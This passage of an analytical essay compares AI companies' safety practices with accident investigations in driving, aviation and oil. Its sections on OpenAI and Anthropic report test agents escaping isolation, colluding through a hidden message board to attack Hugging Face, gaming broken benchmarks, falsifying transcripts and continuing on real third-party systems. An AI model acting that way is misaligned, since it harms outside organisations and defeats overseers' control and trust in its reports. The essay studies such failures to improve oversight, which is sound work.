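The objections apply more to some of the companies' omissions than to others. In governance, a company that adopted the best existing practice would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. In risk analysis, it would score only about 28%, compared with a median of 17%. AI companies as a group may not yet know how to do risk analysis well. But appointing an executive risk officer requires no failure-rate data or theory of neural networks, and nine of the twelve companies scored zero on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's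 *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) described company frameworks as agile and specific to frontier AI, and international standards as more systematic and clearer about what risk means.

### What a document cannot show

A low score does not prove that a company lacks expertise. It may employ former nuclear engineers and publish none of their work. Lawyers may also have removed precise commitments from the policy because vague ones are harder to break. California's fines could strengthen that incentive, since a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer to violate.

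A good safety document can also mislead readers about the company behind it. SaferAI helped write G42's policy, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and then gave it the third-highest score, ahead of Google DeepMind. The policy may be excellent, but its score partly reflects SaferAI's knowledge. The researchers also scored whether a policy contained a process, not how good the process was, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high. A company could also ignore its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

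AI models can also be tested directly. The safety company Gray Swan has launched a public tracker of such tests, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Malicious instructions hidden in the input of Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 2.3% of the time, which was among the best results. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a better score in 62.8% of another set of tests. A single grade for Google DeepMind's safety documents could not predict both results.

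AI companies may also be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main models. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), though changes in the criteria account for some of the fall.

To judge a company's competence, a reviewer would need to see the scenarios behind its thresholds and the hazards it considered and rejected, and to speak with the people who could explain its decisions. Havtil's inspectors obtained that kind of evidence at Vår Energi. A reviewer who read only a published policy citing the right guide would have missed the company's lack of proper criteria.

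## What accident and incident investigations found

After a serious accident, investigators can obtain evidence that a company's published policies leave out, such as internal messages, video and software logs. They can then distinguish what the organisation did not know from what it knew and failed to act on, and ask whether anyone there was in a position to object.

How much readers can trust the findings depends on who investigated. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is independent of companies and regulators. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. In most of the other AI cases, the company or its owner paid for the inquiry, set its scope or carried it out.

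### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

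| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Either stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around her |
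| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The car recorded no sensor failure. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not determine that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside marked crossings.

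Uber was worried about false alarms, so its system waited one second after detecting an emergency before it could brake hard, and did not alert the operator during that time. This delay used up most of the time left before the crash. The system would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then, braking could not prevent it, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Besides the one-second delay, Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when it detected the emergency. With that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph even if it had begun braking at once, up to the maximum rate Uber allowed. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. An engineer who reviewed only the delay or only the build-up limit would have underestimated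 the danger.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because their radar might have interfered with Uber's equipment. Volvo's simulations suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

That left the operator as the last barrier. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It found that the contributing causes were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, and traced all of them to the company's safety culture.

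### What Uber's staff already knew

Uber knew about several of these hazards. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for this, but had not applied that knowledge to the design of its software.

Uber also knew that phone use was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors.

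In autumn 2017 Uber went from two people per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that job simple enough for the driver to do. But the driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice a hazard or see the driver using a phone.

Uber seems not to have understood how badly people monitor a machine that seldom fails. Psychologists had demonstrated this years earlier in simulated industrial work and air traffic control, and the problem gets worse as the automation improves. Lootz raised the same problem in objecting to Norwegian companies' plans for AI.

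Nobody at Uber had the sole job of raising such objections. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Uber described the switch to one operator as an operational decision, so the person responsible for questioning it also ran operations.

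Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing automated vehicles. Federal officials invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but published no evaluations of them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 manufacturers and developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on after moving its own radar to another frequency, and removed the one-second delay. It also set up a separate safety department led by people with long experience in safety management, including one from aviation. Other industries already used many of these measures, so the case supports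 Bergh's view that a lack of safety knowledge matters.

### Cruise's car and Cruise's regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), had a technical failure in October 2023 and then mishandled its dealings with regulators. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise says the car could not have avoided hitting her. But the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

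Moving out of traffic may be sensible after a side impact, but with a person under the car, staying still would have been safer. An analyst using STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, would ask what happens if the car misjudges a collision and then carries out its routine response.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and regulators alleged that the company had withheld important details. GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*).

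The lawyers found that Cruise had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that internet problems cut the video short. Fortune (2024) adds that Cruise at first believed it had shown regulators a version that included the dragging. Cruise therefore knew the most important fact, the dragging, but relied on a video to convey it when one sentence would have been enough. Anyone who had seen the full video knew enough to object, even without training in safety engineering.

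The law firm blamed poor leadership at Cruise, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). GM paid for the report, and the managers it criticised had already left, so its conclusions suited those who remained. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted giving the national road safety regulator a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

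Luu, who published a detailed summary of the law firm's report, says the behaviour the report calls unconscionable is normal in the technology industry. He thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. This is one person's judgement, but if he is right, developers who enter a regulated industry need to learn to deal with regulators as well as to analyse hazards.

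### Boeing's experience was not enough

Unlike Uber and Cruise, which had little history in a hazardous industry, Boeing had built airliners for decades. Its 737 MAX used no machine learning. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a wrong reading from one sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

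Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and apply an existing procedure, although the flight manual did not describe MCAS. The NTSB examined this assumption in a separate 2019 report. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by making the nose go down, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause this. A real sensor fault also set off several other warnings at once, which made the problem harder to recognise.

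Some Boeing staff had seen the danger. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the outcome catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

These people were competent to object, but the design still went ahead. Because of a wrong judgement about pilots, Boeing's formal assessment rated the hazard as less than catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore did not block a function that relied on one sensor.

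The Boeing case suggests that hiring enough engineers from older industries would not by itself make AI companies safe. Such expertise is still useful, since accident investigators used it to identify the fault and Boeing's engineers used it to redesign MCAS to compare two sensors. Like Uber, Boeing relied on a person to correct the machine within a few seconds, without adequate evidence that people could.

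### OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that can use software tools and act over many steps. The tests measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A safety process that begins when a company prepares a product for release would not have covered that model.

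OpenAI had restricted direct internet access, but the isolation also depended on a shared internal service. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI concluded that it needs several overlapping and independent controls and should assume that any one of them may fail, which is also what Havtil asks of barriers on an oil rig.

The report also shows that staff saw warnings weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the shared service unavailable, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, tightened some controls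 and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents in the new tests reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told the public the next day, but the alert that led to the discovery came eleven days after agents in the July tests had reached the internet, and almost eight weeks after the internet access in May.

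Lack of information does not fully explain this delay. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance in early July. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can require several kinds of specialist. It now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test, which suggests that neither was clear enough before. The company expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, whereas on 27 June the test continued by default.

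Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, the AI evaluation organisation. The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The problem began partly with faulty test material, because many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that unintended flaws in the benchmark made impossible.

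OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the warnings in May, the company's own inquiry and its planned remedies. The account of what the on-call staff decided, and why, therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The company could also remove non-public information from the text, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they disclose. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their wording, but they stand by their findings.

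The evidence was difficult to use because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, a problem air accident investigators do not have with flight recorders.

A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for NTSB-level access and editorial independence, required by law if companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

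### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that provided test environments. Much of the time, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

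Neither company knew about the connection. The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

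Uber and OpenAI had seen warnings, but Anthropic describes no warning that its staff ignored. Its failure was more like that of Equinor, which divided responsibility for automated drilling with Transocean and never checked that Transocean's part worked. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped. It decided to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is much like the legal position of a duty holder that uses contractors.

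Checking the connection matters more than reading a sample of results, because a sample can easily miss rare incidents. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A team that read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six. For a 95% chance, it would have had to read about 55,000. One test of whether the machines could reach the internet might have revealed the fault before the first run.

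Anthropic also could not count on its models to stop by themselves. In all four runs that affected one organisation, an older model recognised that the system was real and carried on. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached the same conclusion in another test. Anthropic thinks this may reflect progress but says it cannot conclude this from three uncontrolled incidents. The company had an interest in presenting the incidents favourably, and its post lists several ways they differed from OpenAI's. It was discussing an outside review with METR when it published the post.

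### How common such failures are, and the danger of hindsight

An investigation can trace one failure in detail, but it starts with a case that went wrong. The NTSB examined one developer's fatal crash when dozens of developers were testing cars. Readers cannot tell from its report how many of the others lacked a safety manager, or how many had good controls and no crash. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. OpenAI's case is therefore not unique, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tests the companies ran and how many incidents they missed or kept private.

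Readers who know the outcome can also judge earlier decisions too harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company says some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Suppose its responders handle 500 strange alerts a year and one precedes an attack. That alert looks obvious after the attack, even though it may have looked like the other 499 when it arrived.

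It is fairer to judge the staff by what they knew when they made each decision. On 27 June they knew that agents were using an improvised message board. This was already more than an unexplained alert, but they may reasonably have thought that the activity would stay inside the test environment. By 5 July they had evidence that someone or something had taken control of an internal service. Restarting the tests two days later, while the leaders in charge of the response still did not understand the agents' messages, is harder to defend. Failing to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack is weak evidence of incompetence, since one of the three outside investigators titled her essay on it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

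The same caution applies to Uber, whose engineers later simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. By then the engineers had had six months and knew exactly which crash the software had to avoid. The simulation shows that they could correct the fault, but not that they should have predicted this sequence of errors in March. Uber could have kept the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking without predicting the sequence, because both protect against many kinds of crash.

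## How commercial pressure produces gaps in knowledge

Uber disregarded what it knew about its operators' phone use, but it seems not to have understood how badly people monitor automation. Commercial pressure can produce both failures. Training helps mainly with lack of knowledge, so somebody also needs the authority to make managers act on what they already know.

### From a launch date to an unknown hazard

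Teams under pressure to launch early tend to cut work that nobody will miss on launch day, such as hazard analysis. They would have to explain a missing feature to customers, but the product can look the same with half the hazard analysis. The hazards that the skipped analysis would have found stay unknown, so nobody consciously accepts them. The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said much the same about companies that judge product teams by their launches.

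Companies hire for what they compete on. If customers compare models by what they can do, the company recruits people who build models, and safety specialists join late. By then the team has chosen the sensors, computers and interface, so a specialist can still add a warning or a procedure, but probably not a separate path to the shutdown valve. Until then, the developers have also worked without a colleague who could teach them about safety barriers.

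Customers then perpetuate the gap. A plant operator in a hurry accepts the supplier's assurances, as Vår Energi did, and the supplier learns that customers don't ask for failure data.

Experience often fails to correct these gaps. Suppose a manager skips the hazard analysis on 20 projects, two of which contain a serious fault. If each fault has a 2% chance of causing an accident in any year, the chance of three years without an accident is 0.98^6, or about 89%. About nine in ten such managers would see no accident and conclude that the analysis was unnecessary. When a safety engineer objects to the next project, the manager can cite 20 successes as a reason to overrule the engineer, who knows more about the risk.

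### Rasmussen's drift towards the limit

Jens Rasmussen studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within three limits: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, so work tends to drift away from the first two limits and towards the limit of safe operation.

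People may not notice the drift because hazardous plants have several layers of protection, and weakening one has no visible effect. Suppose an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail together. If each fails once in 100 demands, all three fail once in a million. If three departments each save money and let their safeguard deteriorate to one failure in 20 demands, the accident becomes 125 times as likely, at one in 8,000 demands. The company would still have a 99% chance of getting through 100 demands without an accident.

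Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge. Different people had decided the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable, and none of them could see the combined effect of their decisions. He argues that if the crew had avoided the mistake that set off an accident like this, another mistake would very likely have set it off later.

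Rasmussen also gives reasons why knowledge falls behind. Technology changes faster than management does, and the law changes more slowly than either. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. Managers had also come to treat management as a profession that works the same way in a hospital, a factory or a bank. Rasmussen cites a marine safety official who feared that safety might decline as banks and investors took over from shipping professionals. This concern is close to Bergh's complaint about leaders.

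If Rasmussen is right, safety margins should shrink as cost pressure grows, in several departments at once and well before any accident. A safety campaign should help only while it lasts. An auditor could test this by tracking the same measures every year, such as hours of testing per release or the number of overdue valve inspections. Figures that held steady as competition grew would be evidence against his theory.

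Rasmussen's own evidence is weaker than such a test. He relies on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, which leave out companies that faced the same pressure and kept their safety margins. Chernobyl was a Soviet state plant, so it is an odd example of what he calls an aggressive, competitive environment. Airlines have competed fiercely on price for decades while flying has become much safer. Rasmussen could answer that licensing and accident investigation counter commercial pressure unusually strongly in aviation, and his model allows for a counter-pressure. But unless somebody measures both pressures, the model can fit any outcome after the event.

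His preferred remedy is to show people where the limit lies and let them practise near it, because they tend to use up any extra margin. This is hard with a learned model. A driller can see the pressure approach a fixed threshold, but an ordinary display doesn't show when the kick detector's inputs are nearing the edge of its training data.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a related conclusion from NASA's records. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, and later worked for the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003. In a chapter published by NASA, she compares the two accidents and argues that the engineers had gradually come to see a dangerous fault as normal, a process she calls the "normalisation of deviance". She rejects negligence, ignorance and complacency as explanations.

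On the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded one of the rubber O-rings that seal the joints of the booster rockets. The design specifications did not allow any erosion. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted it, which set a precedent for later flights. The warnings after that were hard to interpret. A repair could seem to have worked because the next flight had no erosion. Severe cases looked too unusual to happen again, and erosion began to look normal when it happened often.

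Each safe shuttle return strengthened the belief that O-ring erosion was acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's last flight but lacked the data to persuade managers. The engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when the managers should have required proof that it was safe.

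NASA had budgeted for replacing damaged heat-shield tiles since the shuttle's design stage, so from the first flight it treated damage from falling foam, which later caused the Columbia accident, as a maintenance matter. Engineers had written memos warning about the O-rings before the Challenger accident, but they wrote none about the foam, so an investigator looking only for ignored warnings would have missed the problem.

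Besides schedule pressure, PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, describes how knowledge was scattered among separate groups and how staff explained away unwelcome test results. NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but did not make time for a thorough hazard analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

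Rasmussen would expect the drift to slow when cost pressure eases. Vaughan's work suggests that engineers would keep accepting the fault because they have already recorded it as harmless. Her explanation would fail in a particular case if the engineers had tightened their limits after each anomaly or found its physical cause before the next flight. Normalisation is also hard to tell from ordinary learning, because many anomalies really are harmless and a study that starts from two lost shuttles cannot show how many. NASA was a government agency with no profits to protect, so tight budgets and deadlines can evidently have this effect without commercial competition.

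Equinor's use of Novos partly fits Vaughan's description, because each installation of the unqualified system on a rig made the next one look more routine. But Equinor knew the criteria were still missing.

### Fear of missing out in the oil industry

In its 2025 interview on AI, Havtil described companies worried about being left behind, and warned that this worry can lead them to set safety aside in order to introduce AI quickly. In her February 2026 slides, Lootz wrote that rapid change and great optimism had produced an atmosphere of "FOMO", the fear of missing out.

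Lootz has met these companies, so her description of the mood deserves some weight. But she names no project that skipped a step to save time, and enthusiasm could explain both the pressure and the weak risk management. Oil companies do not compete to release AI models, and an operator that adopts a drilling system a year late loses some savings but still sells its oil. If managers mainly fear looking old-fashioned, better information about what the systems can do might help more than less competition would.

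### Drafting nuclear licence documents with language models

Some technology companies hope to power their data centres with new nuclear reactors. In the 2024 slides *Microsoft AI for Nuclear Licensing*, Babayan, an AI director at Microsoft, calls licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new projects and says it takes ten years and costs $100 million. Microsoft planned both to buy power from small reactors and to supply software for licensing them. In Babayan's example, a user asks the software for a complete environmental review. The software sends many queries to GPT-4 and smaller models at the same time, then assembles the answers for people to review and refine.

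Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has worked on safety audits of nuclear plants. In Öko-Institut's *Beyond artificial safety*, she objects to having software write safety documents because producing them is "a safety process in itself". To write a safety case, engineers have to work out what could go wrong, compare designs and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. If software writes the text, a company could have the document without having done that thinking. Khlaaf says that treating the process as burdensome paperwork shows how little technology companies understand nuclear safety.

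In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) note that British nuclear principles require duty holders to demonstrate that they understand and control their hazards, and that licensing documents are a means to that end. In one of its sample prompts, Microsoft asks the model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that nobody who needed such help would be qualified to work on a licence. They also doubt that human review would be enough, because people tend to trust automated output and would struggle to spot a subtle omission in convincing text. Careful checking could take longer than writing the document from scratch.

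Some of their evidence is out of date because newer models are far more capable. They cite tests in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a trial in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. But the main objection applies even to a perfect draft, which could leave the engineers unable to explain why their plant is safe. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in permitting.

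Supporters answer that people still make the final check. In Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025), the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory says this about a model based on more than 50 million pages of regulatory documents. The Department of Energy (2026) describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". In its demonstration, a tool from Everstar converted an existing safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into parts of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The tool produced 208 pages in a day, which usually takes a team four to six weeks, and listed missing information. An expert then judged the result rigorous.

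This is a good reply to the broadest form of Khlaaf's objection, because engineers had already done the safety analysis and the tool mostly rearranged it. Finding gaps in an application could also improve safety. The reply is weaker for a tool that writes the analysis itself, and Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) reports that Idaho National Laboratory planned to use a Microsoft tool to create safety and analysis reports for licence applications. The one-day figure covers only the drafting, and checking 208 pages at 15 minutes a page would take another 52 hours. The department doesn't say how many errors its expert found. It also promotes nuclear power, whereas the NRC decides whether to grant a commercial licence.

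The laboratory's own researchers are more tentative. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) hypothesises that language models can speed up licence amendments while improving safety. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues set out to identify the pitfalls as well as the tasks that models can automate.

The NRC is also under pressure, because a presidential order gives it 18 months to reach final decisions on new reactors. The head of Atomic Canyon, which built the Oak Ridge model, told Axios that AI would play a key role in meeting such deadlines. Verma and Williams describe an NRC plan to prepare for AI by hiring people who understand it and setting up a way to review applications. The deadline could leave reviewers with less time just as applicants begin to submit text faster.

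Khlaaf is right that Microsoft's slides present licensing as a cost and a delay. But the slides are sales material, so they cannot show what the nuclear engineers who would use the tool understand. A regulator could find out by asking the applicant's engineers to defend the safety argument in person, without the document. If the engineers can do that, it matters much less how they drafted it.

Some officials want to use AI for more than paperwork. According to 404 Media, a Department of Energy official showed a slide estimating that AI-controlled plants would need less than 5% human intervention in normal operation. Lootz's objection to relying on human monitoring would also apply to these plants.

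### Testing time and pauses at AI companies

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Automation can run known tests faster, but it does less to speed up the search for hazards that nobody has identified.

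Statements by departing staff are harder to interpret. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the equity suggests he meant it. But his warning was about how dangerous the technology is, and does not show that Anthropic cut short a test or left safety staff out of a decision.

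Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is more direct evidence of pressure. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic wrote the original pledge, so ignorance cannot explain the change. One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one, but this reasoning makes a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do.

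Later in the year, however, some developers paused training or delayed models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, after another agent bypassed network restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns,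 but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These decisions were costly, so commercial pressure does not always determine what companies do. The shelved release is the strongest example, because internal tests prompted it before the model reached the public. The pauses that followed incidents are weaker evidence, because NASA also stopped flying when a threat was obvious, and its failures involved ambiguous faults. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue in June after an ambiguous alert. Rasmussen would expect the new caution to fade as attention moves elsewhere, and a few months is too short to tell whether it will. Testing time and the number of delayed releases over the next two years would be better evidence than anything the companies said in September.

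That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. A company can let in evaluators without falling far behind, but it could lose its position if it slowed down alone. Anthropic's choice suggests that Amodei considers the commercial pressure real, though a leading company may also benefit if its rivals agree to slow down.

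### Explanations other than pressure

New technology would leave gaps in knowledge even if nobody competed. Verma and Williams found that nuclear regulators recognised the need to govern AI but had taken few concrete measures, while researchers and plant staff were already using it. If newness were the main cause, the gaps should close with experience, but in Norway's automated drilling, Equinor still lacked adequate qualification criteria in 2025, five years after the Valhall audit raised the same problem. Unclear rules are a better excuse for gaps in AI than in automated drilling, since Havtil explained how its regulations apply to AI only in 2025.

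The effects of commercial pressure are hard to separate from those of a shortage of experts. Respondents to the HSE and Sphera surveys said they lacked people with AI skills, and a company without a tight deadline would have trouble hiring them too. But it could give its own engineers six months to learn, which a company with a launch next month would not do. Comparing firms that recruit from the same labour market but work to different deadlines would help to separate the two causes.

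Commercial motives can also favour care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. An AI company might therefore be unable to excuse a missing hazard analysis by showing that its competitors had none either. The paper also cites research in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged nuclear operators by how well they managed risk, and not only by whether they met minimum requirements. Good records could earn a company cheaper insurance and protect it in court.

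This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount in a lawsuit. The Price-Anderson Act creates a similar limit for American nuclear operators by capping their liability for an accident.

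## Safety cases and how AI developers have used them

A safety case is a written explanation of why a system is safe enough to use, with enough detail for someone else to find the mistakes in it. Commercial pressure does the most harm when nobody has to give such an explanation. AI companies have been using parts of the method since 2024, but some of the engineers who know it best think the companies have adopted too little of it.

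### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a shutdown system is acceptably safe. The claim's meaning depends on its context, which includes the version of the system, where and how people will use it, and how much risk counts as acceptable. The author divides the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and keeps dividing them until evidence can support each one directly. The evidence might be a test result, a calculation or an inspection record. The argument explains why the evidence supports a sub-claim, and why the sub-claims together establish the claim above them. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree of boxes.

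Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim they support must be true. This often requires an extra claim that is easy to forget. For example, an engineer who argues that a machine is safe because six hazards are under control must also show that it has no other hazards.

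They also want the case to record doubts about itself, which they call defeaters. A defeater can challenge any part of the case, and the author has to refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted doubts stay on file, so a reviewer with the same worry can see how the author answered it.

Finally, safety cases separate what was measured from what the author wants to conclude. For example, testers might attack a system for two weeks and find no way in. The author can report that as a measurement, but to make the much more useful claim that there is no way in, the author also needs a reason to believe the testers would have found one.

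### A fragment for a training run

Suppose a company wants to train AI agents on hacking tasks inside a closed group of computers. Part of its safety case might look like this (the figures are invented for illustration).

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The chance that an agent reaches an outside computer during the run is below 1% | The sub-claims below |
| Context | One named model, a three-week run, and the computers as configured on the first day | Configuration record |
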